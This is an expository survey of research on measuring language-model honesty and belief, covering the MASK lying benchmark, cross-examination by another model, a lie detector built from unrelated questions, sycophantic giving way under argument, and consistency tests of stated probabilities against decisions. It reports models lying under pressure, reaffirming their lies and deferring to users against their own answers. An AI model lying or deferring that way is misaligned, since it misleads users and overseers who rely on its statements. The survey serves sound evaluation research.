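Ren and colleagues wrote 1,500 items, kept 500 of them private to detect models that had trained on the test, and evaluated 30 models. Among the ten leading models in their table, the lying rate ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. These rates come from one answer to each pressure prompt. When the researchers ran every prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once, the rates for these two models rose to 42.1% and 71.2%. One honest answer under pressure is therefore weak evidence that a model would answer the same way again.

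They also measured how the amount of computing used to train 27 models correlated with their accuracy and honesty. Spearman's rank correlation, which is +1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, was +0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. Models trained with more computing therefore tended to be more accurate but to lie more often.

Part of the second result, the negative correlation between scale and honesty, comes from how the score works. Honesty is 1 − P(lie), where P(lie) is the share of items on which the model lies, so evasive answers and "no belief" verdicts raise it. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied on 13.1% of items and so scored 86.9%, but it openly stated its belief on only 13.9%. When Ren and colleagues removed the "no belief" cases, the negative correlation became weaker but did not disappear. When they also ran each prompt ten times,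 they found no correlation. The evidence that scale alone does not make models honest is therefore stronger than the evidence that scale makes them lie more.

The automated judge adds some error. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their final labels matched the judge's 86.4% of the time. Errors of this size could not plausibly explain the 36-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 2, but they could easily explain a gap of two or three points.

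The 2025 lying rates are out of date. On the current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *MASK*, which uses the 500 private items, honesty scores range from 42.4% to 96.28%. The highest score corresponds to a lying rate of under 4%. Most of the improvement came by September 2025, when Scale AI's *MASK* already listed a top score of 96.13%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.33% when it reasoned before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, scored 82.13% with reasoning and 72.27% without it. An evaluator who compares two systems should therefore record each one's settings, such as whether it reasoned before answering, as well as its name.

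The improvement is uneven. The 2026 replication tested seven newer models on the public items and found that most still fitted the old pattern, with several on or below the original trend line for honesty. Two models were much more honest than the trend predicted and ranked at or near the top for accuracy. The replication is one person's project, and the preview gives no scores, but like the leaderboard, it suggests that a highly capable model need not give way to this kind of pressure.

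Even a high score doesn't show how often a model states its belief. Scale Labs reports that about 25% to 35% of responses, depending on the model, are evasive or lack a clear belief. According to its creators' announcement, *The MASK Benchmark* also counts lies of omission as evasion. Two models could both score 95% even if one states its view plainly and the other avoids the question, but only the first would provide much evidence for comparing beliefs.

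### Why a pressure prompt must not supply evidence

Ren and colleagues exclude any pressure prompt that includes the claim "new evidence suggests X" or a well-researched case for X. Such a prompt might change what the model believes, and the test would then count a change of belief as a lie.

For example, suppose a model choosing between 350°F and 450°F has a credence of 0.9 in 350°F. A prompt saying that an oven maker would prefer the higher figure gives the model no reason to think that figure correct, but a prompt describing new experiments by food scientists does. If the model considers such a report 20 times as likely when 450°F is right as when 350°F is right, its odds in favour of 350°F fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 20, which is a credence of about 0.31. If it now answers 450°F, it is stating what it believes. But the evaluator collected the neutral answer of 350°F without the report, and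 would label the new answer a lie after comparing the two.

The comparison works only if reading the pressure prompt doesn't change the answer the model would give to a neutral question. An evaluator can check this by removing the pressure within the same conversation and asking again. Ren and colleagues did something similar with GPT-4o. After each pressured response, they sent a message meant to take the model out of its assigned role and asked whether that response was a lie. GPT-4o's answers matched the benchmark's verdicts 83.6% of the time, excluding evasive cases. This suggests that the pressure had usually changed what GPT-4o said without changing its view. Some mismatches may have occurred because the model stayed in its role.

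Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, pushed the activations of seven open models in a direction associated with honest replies while the models answered. In six cases, this made the model more honest than both its unaltered version and a version altered at a single layer. Llama 3.1 8B's honesty rose from 20.8% to 38.0% without retraining, so the model had probably kept some of the information it misreported under pressure.

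Góral and colleagues' percentages are not comparable with the leaderboard's. Ren and colleagues found that the same Llama model was openly honest on 18.8% of items and lied on 23.5%, which would give it a leaderboard-style score of 76.5%, the share of items on which it did not lie. Góral and colleagues' starting figure of 20.8% is close to 18.8%, so they appear to have counted only openly honest answers. Their method might therefore have reduced evasion as well as lying. They also used a different judge and acknowledge that the choice of judge could affect their results.

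MASK's definition of lying includes an intention to make someone believe the false statement, but Ren and colleagues rely on the scenarios to imply that intention and do not check for it separately. A model might regard the oven brochure as role-play, which would matter a good deal when judging its honesty. It matters less to an evaluator who wants to know what the model believes, because the brochure is poor evidence of that either way.

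### Cross-examination by another model

A pressure test needs a suitable incentive for every claim, while *cross-questioning* starts from an answer the model has already given. The evaluator bases each new question on earlier replies, looking for contradictions. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) automated this process with two roles. The *examinee* makes a claim, such as that Hera is the Greek god of marriage. The *examiner*, which can be another model or the same model with different instructions, tries to establish whether the claim is correct by questioning the examinee, without access to outside sources.

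The examiner receives the claim and writes opening questions. After reading the answers, it can ask more questions for up to five rounds, then declares the claim correct or incorrect. It asked six or seven questions on average. In the Hera case, the examinee answered the opening questions by saying that Hymenaeus is the god of marriage and Hera is the goddess of marriage, and the examiner rejected the original claim.

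Cohen and colleagues read 96 of these examinations to see how the examiners worked. In about 60% of them, the examiner reworded the original question, and in about half it repeated or reworded one of its own questions. Examiners also asked about things that had to be true if the claim was. For the claim that Ben Affleck directed *The Town*, one asked whether he is known for directing films. Questions of this kind appeared in 87.5% of the examinations in which ChatGPT correctly exposed a false claim, and in 70% of those in which GPT-3 did. ChatGPT broke claims into smaller parts in about 75% of cases and GPT-3 in about 10%, which may help explain why ChatGPT was the better examiner.

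The researchers used 1,000 questions from each of four collections of factual questions. In one setting, GPT-3 was both examiner and examinee, and the researchers counted a claim as rejected if at least two of three examinations went against it. On the collection called LAMA, this method detected 77.9% of the false claims, and 80.7% of the claims it rejected were false. Asking GPT-3 whether it was sure detected only 17.9% of the false claims. In 9% to 15% of examinations the examiner reached no clear verdict, and the researchers counted these as rejections. An evaluator studying belief should keep such cases separate, because they may reflect the examiner's indecision and be weak evidence about the examinee.

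It is less clear how much the adaptive follow-up questions contributed. Cohen and colleagues scored the method by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of false claims exposed and the share of rejections that were right. They report that GPT-3's F1 on the Natural Questions collection fell from 78.0 to 68.3 without follow-ups, and conclude that follow-ups are important. But the 78.0 came from a majority vote over three examinations, and a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5. If the version without follow-ups also used a single examination, the follow-ups added only 0.2 points here and at most 3.9 on the other collections, and most of the gain came from repeating the examination.

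Another of their experiments comes closer to testing sincerity. The researchers asked models to give false answers on purpose, such as that Fontenay is in Antarctica, and then ran the examination on these claims. With ChatGPT as examiner and a majority vote, the method rejected between 87.1% and 98.6% of them, depending on the collection. All the claims were false, so an examiner that rejected everything would have scored 100%. The result is informative only because the method also accepted many correct claims in the main experiments.

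Cross-examination often failed when the examinee gave further false answers that supported the first one. One examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, when it has six, and gave the same number when the examiner asked how many there are. In about 80% of examinations where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examinee had answered at least one of the examiner's questions incorrectly. Cohen and colleagues suggest that in such cases the model may have many false beliefs that are consistent with each other.

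Consistent answers built on a false claim are a failure if the aim is to find factual errors, but they can be useful evidence for an evaluator who is looking for beliefs. Suppose a model answers that cakes bake at 450°F, that their crusts burn only above 550°F and that bakeries budget for very hot ovens. All three answers are wrong, but they fit together as a sincere believer's would. A model that has just invented the 450°F figure is more likely to contradict itself when it has to explain why the crust doesn't burn. Slocum and colleagues used a related test when they debated with models that had an implanted fact.

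An examiner that shares the examinee's errors can't detect them. Suppose both models wrongly believe that 350°F equals 200°C. If the examinee gives the oven setting as 350°F and then as 200°C, the examiner sees agreement where a better-informed examiner would see a contradiction. Shared errors also affect which questions the examiner asks, since an examiner that thinks 450°F is normal has no reason to ask about the burnt crust. An examiner with shared errors can still notice a direct conflict, such as "350°F" in one reply and "425°F" in another. In two of the three settings in *LM vs LM*, the same model played both roles, so the examiner and examinee probably shared many errors. An examiner from another developer may help, although different models also share errors, to a measurable degree. Adding a list of independently checked facts is safer.

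Adaptive questioning also makes two systems harder to compare. If system A's first reply leads to questions about crusts and system B's leads to questions about Celsius, the systems will have answered different questions. One solution is to collect every question from both examinations and ask both systems all of them in fresh conversations. The evaluator uses the examinations to find revealing questions, but compares only the answers both systems gave under the same conditions.

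### Detecting lies with unrelated questions

Once a model has lied, it may keep defending the lie. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3.5, without being told to, reaffirmed its lies in more than 80% of cases when asked follow-up questions. They therefore built a lie detector from questions unrelated to the suspected lie.

The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it was wrong and the model answered the same question correctly under an ordinary prompt. This excludes mistakes made out of ignorance. To get training data for the detector, they asked GPT-3.5 factual questions, telling it to lie in some cases and to tell the truth in others.

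The detector uses 48 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 24 concern lying (for instance, whether it is ever wrong to lie), 10 are factual and 14 are ambiguous or meaningless. One of the last group asks whether "swift idea quakes" are green. The evaluator asks one question after the suspected lie, records the reply, returns the conversation to the point just after the lie and asks the next. This prevents the answer to one question from influencing the answer to another. The detector then combines the 48 answers in a logistic regression:

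P(lie) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(w<sub>0</sub> + w<sub>1</sub>a<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>48</sub>a<sub>48</sub>)</sup>)

Here a<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the model answers yes to question i and 0 if it answers no. Training sets the weights w so that the formula separates the known lies from the honest answers as well as possible.

Although the detector was trained only on lies that GPT-3.5 had been instructed to tell, it also worked on other models, on models trained to lie, on answers that went along with a user's mistaken opinion, and on lies told by a model playing a salesperson. Pacchiardi and colleagues did not expect this and do not fully understand why it happens.

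A co-author gave one reason in *I don’t find the lie detection results that surprising*. On one dataset, a model that had just lied still answered "yes" 73% of the time when asked whether its statement was accurate, compared with 95% for an honest model. By Bayes' theorem, a "yes" multiplies the odds of honesty by only 95/73, or about 1.3, although the co-author calls it strong evidence of honesty. A "no" is more informative, because it multiplies the odds of a lie by 27/5, or 5.4. Ten independent answers that each multiplied the odds by 1.3 would together multiply them by almost 14, but answers that follow the same lie are unlikely to be fully independent.

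Pacchiardi and colleagues did not test whether the detector finds lies that a model learned as a by-product of reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards some of its outputs and not others. Their definition of a lie also requires a wrong answer. Berger later found that some models reliably mislead users without saying anything false, a kind of deception the detector was not trained on. Even when the detector works, it indicates only that an answer was insincere. This suggests that the model believes the opposite if the question is yes-or-no, but leaves its belief unknown if the question has many possible answers, such as a baking temperature.

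This detector and MASK also both depend on the assumption that a model's answer to an ordinary question expresses its belief. Suppose a developer trains a model to give 350°F in every conversation because of a sponsorship deal, but the model relies on 400°F when it controls an oven. The model would answer 350°F even to neutral questions, so MASK would record that as its belief, and Pacchiardi and colleagues' rule would not count the answer as a lie. Neutral wording may not remove an incentive that training has built in, so evaluators also need evidence from how a model uses the claim.

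### Giving way in an argument

An examiner can also argue against a claim to see whether the model abandons it. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) chose claims on which much else seems to depend. They tried to persuade models that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo landing was fake, that evolution is false, that 2 + 2 = 5 and that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. They reasoned that a core belief should survive an argument its holder can't answer. Most people shown a clever proof that 2 + 2 = 5 would conclude that the proof has a flaw, even if they couldn't find it.

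The researchers used four kinds of challenge, none of which contained evidence about the claim. They questioned whether a model that had only learned patterns from data could know anything, appealed to friendship or trust, used the model's earlier concessions against it, or criticised how it was arguing. They counted a model as giving way if it endorsed the false statement or explicitly suspended judgement on the true one.

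One study tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors in February 2026, and every model gave way at some point. The earlier group, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, typically gave way within three to eight turns, and appeals to the relationship were enough to move all eight. Some of the successors, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted those appeals and gave way only after longer arguments about whether they could know anything and about their style of reasoning.

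The study shows that these failures can occur, but not how often they do. Sokol and colleagues ran each test in five fresh conversations and counted a model as failing if it gave way in any of them. If a model gave way in one conversation out of ten, five independent conversations would include at least one failure 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). They also describe the procedure inconsistently. In the methods section, they say they ended a conversation as soon as the model gave way, but in the caption to their chart of results, they say all conversations continued for 20 turns. The difference matters because a model that later returned to its original answer might only have been humouring the user.

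Sokol and colleagues conclude that the tested claims were not core beliefs for these models under these conditions. They acknowledge other explanations, including that a model was following instructions or accommodating the user. Some of their prompts make those explanations plausible. One asked the model to state the falsehood "plainly as our shared ground", with no caveats, so a model that complied may only have been following that instruction. The researchers excluded openly hypothetical replies, but a model can also play along without labelling its reply hypothetical. After accepting that the Earth was flat, GPT-4o described horizons as edges and the sun as a lamp circling overhead. That could be a new belief spreading to related claims or a story told at the user's request.

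### Weak belief, deference or reasonable revision

A model may abandon an answer under questioning for three main reasons. It may have held the belief weakly, it may have received a good reason to change its mind, or it may have kept the belief and changed its answer to suit the questioner. The last of these is *deference*, or "sycophancy" in much of the machine-learning literature. Sokol and colleagues cite earlier research that found deference to be common in models trained on human ratings, probably because raters preferred agreeable answers.

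The transcript alone often fits all three, so evaluators need comparison conditions. Suppose a model answers 350°F and then switches to 450°F after a user argues for it. Each explanation predicts a different pattern when the evaluator changes one feature of the conversation:

| Change to the conversation | Weak belief | Deference | Reasonable revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user insists on 450°F but gives no argument | Answer may change | Answer changes | Answer stays at 350°F |
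| The argument appears in a document, and the user has no stake in it | Answer changes | Answer stays at 350°F | Answer changes |
| The user insists on a falsehood about something the model firmly believes | Answer stays the same | Answer changes | Answer stays the same |
| After the argument, a different user asks for oven code | Setting varies between runs | Code uses 350°F | Code uses 450°F |

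To separate deference from reasonable revision, the first and third conditions apply social pressure without evidence, and the second presents evidence without social pressure. The last condition tests which figure the model relies on when it is no longer under pressure from the person who argued for 450°F. These predictions are simplified, since a model can both hold a belief weakly and be deferential.

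The core-beliefs study would have been stronger if it had included less important claims for comparison. If the models give "2 + 2 = 4" special protection, the same arguments should overturn a minor fact about a village much sooner. Another useful check is whether a sceptical argument affects every claim it applies to. The argument that a model can't verify its training data counts equally against the Earth being round and Paris being in France, so a consistent sceptic would suspend judgement on both. A model that suspends judgement only on the claim the user is attacking is probably deferring to the user.

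Others' opinions are a harder case, because they can be both social pressure and evidence. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, a model abandoned the name Marcelo Viana for Jacob Palis when told that other agents favoured Palis. Suppose the model's credence in Viana was 0.9, and three independent agents, each right 80% of the time when choosing between the two, all named Palis. Each opinion divides the odds for Viana by four, so the odds fall from 9:1 to 9:64 and the credence falls to about 0.12, which makes changing the answer reasonable. If the three agents had copied one source, their opinions would count only once, the credence would be about 0.69, and a model that still switched to Palis would be deferring to the number of agents who agreed. Evaluators can test for this by stating how reliable and independent the other agents are, and varying both.

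Two systems that give way at the same point in an argument may share only a tendency to defer, which similar training could produce in both. If one gives way and the other resists, they may still share the belief and differ only in how readily they please a user. An evaluator should therefore compare the two systems' neutral answers and use the pressure conditions to decide how far to trust each answer. If system A says 450°F only to the user who insists on it and still writes 350°F into the oven code, its neutral answer of 350°F remains good evidence of its belief. If system B's oven code varies between runs after the same argument, its matching neutral answer is weaker evidence, and the match may hide a large difference in credence.

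## Inferring belief from stated probabilities and choices

Oven code is useful evidence about a model's beliefs because writing it involves a choice. Decision theorists have long inferred people's beliefs from their choices, and evaluators have adapted these methods to check whether language models act on what they say.

### Bets and scoring rules

The simplest method is to offer a person a choice between two bets, one that pays a dollar if claim P is true and one that pays a dollar if claim Q is true. Someone who wants the dollar will pick the claim that seems likelier, so the choice shows which credence is higher but not how high either is. To get a number, an experimenter can ask for a credence and pay the person according to a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which an honest report earns the most on average.

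The best-known example uses the Brier score. In the version that Herrmann and Levinstein describe, a person who reports x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If the person's actual credence is p, the expected payment is:

E(x) = p[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − p)(1 − x²)

Multiplying this out and collecting terms gives:

E(x) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (x − p)²

The report x appears only in the last term, which lowers the expected payment unless x = p. Someone with a credence of 0.8 that cakes bake at 350°F can therefore expect 84 cents for reporting 0.8 but only 80 cents for reporting 1. Another plausible formula would reward exaggeration. If the payment were x dollars for a true claim and 1 − x dollars for a false one, the same person could expect 68 cents for reporting 0.8 and 80 cents for reporting 1.

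The derivation assumes that people want as much money as possible on average. Herrmann and Levinstein's objection that nobody can pay a language model applies here, and it is unclear whether a model would care about money even if it could receive it, so a promise of payment is just more text in the prompt.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, measured the effect of such text by asking GPT-5 (at two reasoning settings), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout how likely a patient was to have a condition, with and without a statement that answers would be scored by squared error. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, adding the statement changed the answers about as much as repeating the question did. Llama's answers typically moved by about 0.22, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.10 across repeated answers to the ordinary prompt. GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 may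 already have been answering sincerely, or the statement may have given them no incentive.

One reply to the objection is that evaluators can check a model's hypothetical decisions against each other even when nothing is at stake. They can ask for a probability in one conversation, a medical decision in another and a response to a bet in a third. If all three answers reflect the same degree of belief, they should be consistent, even if the evaluator doesn't know the model's preferences. Inconsistent answers suggest that at least one was not based on the same belief as the others. Consistency is weaker evidence of sincerity, because a model could keep up the same pretence in its statements and its choices.

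### Whether stated probabilities fit together

Before comparing statements with choices, an evaluator can compare a model's stated probabilities with one another. Credences are *coherent* if they obey the rules of probability. Two of the simplest rules are:

P(c) + P(not-c) = 1

P(a and b) ≤ P(a), and P(a and b) ≤ P(b)

*Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives the classical argument for coherence, which is that anyone who violates the rules of probability is exposed to a sure loss. Suppose a system has a credence of 0.6 that cakes usually bake at 350°F and also 0.6 that they don't, and will pay 60 cents for a bet on either claim that returns one dollar if the claim is true. It pays $1.20 for the two bets and collects one dollar, so it loses 20 cents whichever claim is true. People fail this consistency test, as they do others. In the *conjunction fallacy*, they judge "A and B" more likely than A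 alone.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used the sure loss to score how inconsistent a model's forecasts are. They wrote groups of logically related questions about future events, asked a model each question separately and calculated the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against its answers. They tested ten logical rules and counted a failure when this profit was at least as large as the guaranteed profit against a model that gives a claim a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of 2024, failed the negation rule 58% of the time and a conjunction rule 24%.

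Some of these rules are easy to satisfy without a view on anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation check and two others. Their formulas imply that it would pass seven of the ten. It would fail the rule P(a) × P(b given a) = P(a and b), because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. Violations of this rule also correlated strongly with inaccurate forecasts, at 0.92 on the prediction-market questions and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. For the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36.

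Newer models seldom break the simplest rules of probability. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never violated the conjunction rule in English, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 5% of items and Mistral Large on 10%. All five did worse on a test of whether a probability moves steadily in one direction as a condition becomes stronger, getting 28% to 33% of those comparisons the wrong way round.

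Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models on a more demanding rule, the law of total probability. To find the probability of X, this rule takes each possible state z of some unknown, multiplies its probability by the probability of X in that state, and adds the results:

P(X) = P(z<sub>1</sub>)P(X given z<sub>1</sub>) + P(z<sub>2</sub>)P(X given z<sub>2</sub>) + …

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to a baker's oven having a fan. It also assigns a probability of 0.1 to 350°F being the right setting if the oven has a fan, and 0.9 if the oven is conventional. Its overall probability for 350°F should then be 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58. If it answers 0.75 when asked directly, its answer depends on how the evaluator divides up the question.

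Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation and compared the direct answer with the sum. The average gap was only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the largest average gap, equivalent to about nine points for probabilities near 50%. Simpler checks that probabilities add up to 1 passed almost everywhere, so they would have missed most of the incoherence.

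Potash also distinguished instability from lasting incoherence by asking some questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, so an evaluator who used one wording would have rated them as equally incoherent. But GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of its incoherence. Gemini's gaps tended to persist in every wording.

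These results concern reasoning from evidence in the prompt, because Potash supplied all the relevant records and used invented names where a model might otherwise have answered from memory. A model could pass and still have learned incoherent views about cakes in training.

Asking related questions in separate conversations is a stricter test of coherence than asking them in one, because within one conversation a model can use its earlier answer of 0.7 for a claim to give 0.3 for the negation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that beliefs elicited in different conversations often violated basic rules, whereas stronger models were mostly coherent within one conversation.

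### One number behind sixteen answers

A model might state coherent probabilities but not use them when it makes decisions. Smolin and Wilder tested for this by asking whether one number per case could account for both a model's statements and its choices. They used 500 cases from each of three domains, and each case had one unknown with a yes-or-no answer. In the medical cases, the unknown was whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In transcripts of the party game Werewolf, it was whether a particular player was a werewolf. In social-science experiments, it was whether the average survey response was higher under condition A than under condition B.

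They gave nine models 16 prompts about each case. For the kidney cases, these were:

| Kind of output | Number of prompts | What the model had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical probability | 1 | Estimate the probability of kidney disease |
| Verbal scale | 1 | Choose from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |
| Probability range | 1 | Choose one of five ranges |
| Plain decision | 1 | Recommend for or against screening |
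| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least, say, 20% |
| Bet | 4 | Accept or decline a bet that gains, say, 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not |
| Decision with unequal costs | 4 | Decide when missing a case is, say, four times as costly as a needless screening |

The last three kinds are the same decision in different forms. A bet that gains r points or loses one is worth accepting when pr > 1 − p, which means p > 1/(r + 1). With r = 4, the threshold is 20%. Screening is worthwhile above the same threshold when a missed case is four times as bad as a needless screening. Smolin and Wilder used thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3% in all three forms.

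They then assumed that each case has a hidden number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief that the answer is yes. The equation that links z to a yes-or-no choice is:

logit Pr(a<sub>j</sub> = 1 given z) = α<sub>j</sub> + β<sub>j</sub> logit(z), with β<sub>j</sub> > 0

Here logit(z) is ln(z ÷ (1 − z)), and a<sub>j</sub> = 1 means the model chooses the "yes" action, such as accepting a bet, in response to prompt j. A larger β<sub>j</sub> makes the choice depend more sharply on z. The model is equally likely to choose either action at the switching point, where logit(z) = −α<sub>j</sub>/β<sub>j</sub>. Suppose the switching point for a bet is z = 0.2 and β<sub>j</sub> is 3, which makes α<sub>j</sub> about 4.16. The model accepts the bet about 83% of the time when z is 0.3 and about 8% when z is 0.1.

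The equation for the numerical probability assumes that the model's report equals z on average, with some noise. This puts z on the same scale as a probability.

Smolin and Wilder tested the whole scheme by using it to make predictions. For each model and domain, they estimated the α's and β's from one set of cases. In new cases, they inferred z from the model's three probability judgements alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also predicted the judgements from the decisions. They scored the predictions by *concordance*, the share of pairs of cases put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ordering would score 1. The strongest models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower.

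The equations still worked for the strongest models in unfamiliar conditions. Smolin and Wilder estimated the equations from two of the three forms of decision and used them to predict choices in the third, or from two domains to predict choices in the other. The predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in the strongest models' choices, but were considerably less accurate for weaker models. By the interpretationist standard, success in unfamiliar conditions is better evidence for belief than success on familiar prompts.

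For the best models, the numerical probability alone was more than 90% as predictive as all the other answers combined. An evaluator who can ask only one question should therefore ask for a probability, at least with a strong model on cases like these.

### Why the equations must be restricted

Without limits on the equations, a single number could reproduce any behaviour. For example, z = 0.1011 could encode "yes" to the first, third and fourth prompts and "no" to the second, in which case a higher z would not mean greater confidence. Testing z's predictions on answers not used to estimate it makes such encoding harder, but z could still label types of case, such as patients for whom the model recommends screening and declines every bet.

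Smolin and Wilder impose two restrictions to prevent this. First, β<sub>j</sub> must be positive, so a higher z makes every "yes" action more likely. Second, they assume that the answers to a case are independent once z is fixed, so nothing else about the case can link them. If a model's behaviour is predictable under these restrictions, then z, like a belief, comes in degrees and guides many choices in the expected direction. Loosening the equations to allow two hidden numbers per case or more flexible rising curves barely changed the predictions.

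Under these restrictions, a model can still act on a belief in an unexpected way. For example, it might say that an event is 60% likely but refuse a bet on it at 2:1 odds, perhaps because it avoids risk. The weaker models often switched at a point other than the instructed threshold, and their switching point was often higher for bets than for equivalent decisions. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models may have degrees of belief that are not exact probabilities.

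Some scores are harder to interpret because Smolin and Wilder kept only the cases in which all 16 answers were readable. For Llama 3.1 70B, that was 63% of the Werewolf cases, and its score in that domain might have been different if they had included the other 37%.

### When a decision reveals more than the stated probability

Yamin and colleagues applied a stricter test, which assumes that the stated probability is the model's belief and looks for evidence against that assumption. They used four medical tasks, on structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. In one conversation, they asked a model for the probability of the condition. In another, they gave it the same case and asked whether it could make a diagnosis and which one it would choose if it had to. They treated "can't decide" as a third possible action. They tested 16 combinations of model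 and task, counting GPT-5 at two reasoning settings as two models. Each combination had 200 cases and five repetitions.

If the stated probability is the model's real belief, it should satisfy two conditions. The first is *sufficiency*, which means that the model's decision adds no information about the true diagnosis once the evaluator knows the stated probability. Suppose a model reports a 70% chance that the oven runs hot in each of two kitchens, but lowers the dial only in the kitchen where the oven does run hot. If this happens regularly, the model has information that its reports leave out. The second condition is that decisions should shift consistently towards the "yes" action as the stated probability rises.

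Yamin and colleagues make almost no assumptions about the model's preferences, but they do assume that these depend only on the action and the true diagnosis. If preferences could also vary with every detail of the patient, some set of preferences would explain any pattern of decisions, so no pattern could fail the test. Smolin and Wilder's restrictions on z serve the same purpose.

All 16 combinations failed the sufficiency test, but many of the failures were small. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting and 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout. In half of the combinations, the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero. Decisions followed the stated probability more reliably, clearly shifting in the right direction as it rose in nine combinations. Only Llama on the fever task clearly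 violated this condition.

In both studies, stated probabilities are imperfect but useful guides to what strong models do, and worse guides for weaker models. Yamin and colleagues count any information missing from a stated probability as evidence that it isn't the model's full belief. Smolin and Wilder expect some to be missing, because they regard each stated probability as one noisy measurement. If the stated probability varies between runs, a decision can add information just by being a second measurement of the same state, as a second thermometer improves an estimate of the temperature. A model can therefore fail the sufficiency test even if it has a single underlying belief.

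Smolin and Wilder ran a similar check using z, estimated from all 16 answers, instead of a single report. For highly capable models, the decisions contained little information beyond z, below 5% on their measure. But the 16 answers included the decision being tested, which probably made this figure smaller. The two studies also share an author, Bryan Wilder, and much of their theory, so the second does not independently replicate the first.

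Passing both of Yamin and colleagues' conditions would show only that a model behaves like some roughly rational agent that believes the stated probability. As they acknowledge, it would not prove that the report is sincere. For example, a model that always reported the square of its credence, such as 0.64 when its credence is 0.8, would pass both conditions, because squaring preserves all the information and the order of the cases.

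A model's decisions can also fit its stated probabilities when those probabilities are inconsistent with each other. Yamin and colleagues tested whether their models' stated probabilities obeyed the law of total probability. Models that did better on the decision tests did not necessarily do better on this one, so an evaluator needs both kinds of test.

### Whose belief the answers reveal

All these methods combine answers from many conversations and attribute the result to "the model". But the belief might belong to a single conversation or to a *persona*, a character such as a cautious doctor that a model can adopt in many conversations.

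Smolin and Wilder's finding that separate runs of a model diverge comes from a branching experiment. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five separate times, without asking for a number. They then continued each piece of reasoning five times, asking for a probability. With 30 cases, this produced 750 probabilities for each model in each domain. If the reasoning made no difference, the five answers that followed one piece would be no closer to each other than to the other answers about the same case.

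They were closer. Differences in a model's reasoning typically explained about half of the variation in its answers to the same case. In Werewolf, for example, one run might conclude that a player who urges others to speak is hiding something, while another concludes that the player is being helpful, and each run's later answers would follow its conclusion.

A further experiment used 20 pieces of reasoning per case and collected all 16 kinds of output after each one. Evidence from another run usually still helped predict an answer, but answers that followed the same piece of reasoning generally predicted one another better, sometimes by a wide margin. The base model therefore seems to have a general tendency towards certain beliefs, and a more specific belief seems to form in each conversation. The size of the effect is uncertain for current models, since neither of the two models tested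 was among the strongest. Half of the variation within a case could also be a small amount if all the answers about that case are close together.

Two systems can have the same average credence but differ in how much their credences vary between conversations. For example, system A might give a credence of about 0.5 in every conversation, while system B gives 0.1 in half of its conversations and 0.9 in the other half. Both average about 0.5, but B is never as uncertain as A in any single conversation. An evaluator should therefore compare the spread of credences over many fresh conversations as well as the average.

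Smolin and Wilder mention personas as other possible holders of beliefs but did not test them. A similar experiment could branch on roles instead of reasoning, giving one model the same cases in two roles, a cautious doctor and a keen gambler. If answers clustered by role across many conversations, that would be some evidence that personas hold beliefs. To rule out role-play, the evaluator would also have to check choices made after the role ends.

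### Putting two systems on the same scale

Suppose an evaluator infers z = 0.8 for systems A and B on the claim that a certain oven runs hot. The match is evidence of a shared credence only if 0.8 means the same thing for both systems. Smolin and Wilder estimated their equations separately for each model and used that model's probability reports to set the scale of z. Their method is enough to predict what one model will do, but it doesn't guarantee that values of z are comparable between models.

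Choices alone cannot determine the scale of L = logit(z). If L is replaced everywhere with L′ = sL + t, for any positive s and any t, then changing β<sub>j</sub> to β<sub>j</sub>/s and α<sub>j</sub> to α<sub>j</sub> − β<sub>j</sub>t/s leaves every predicted choice the same. The same behaviour could therefore correspond to z = 0.6 or z = 0.8, and only an extra assumption, or *anchor*, can decide between them.

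An evaluator can anchor a system's credence to the probabilities it reports or to its responses to stated thresholds. Suppose A and B both report an average probability of 0.8 that the oven runs hot. The evaluator then tells each system to lower the dial if that probability is at least some threshold. A lowers it for thresholds up to 0.8, but B does so only for thresholds up to 0.6. Both systems have a credence of 0.8 if the evaluator uses their reports, but B's credence is 0.6 if the evaluator uses their choices, and the resulting gap of 0.2 exceeds most tolerances.

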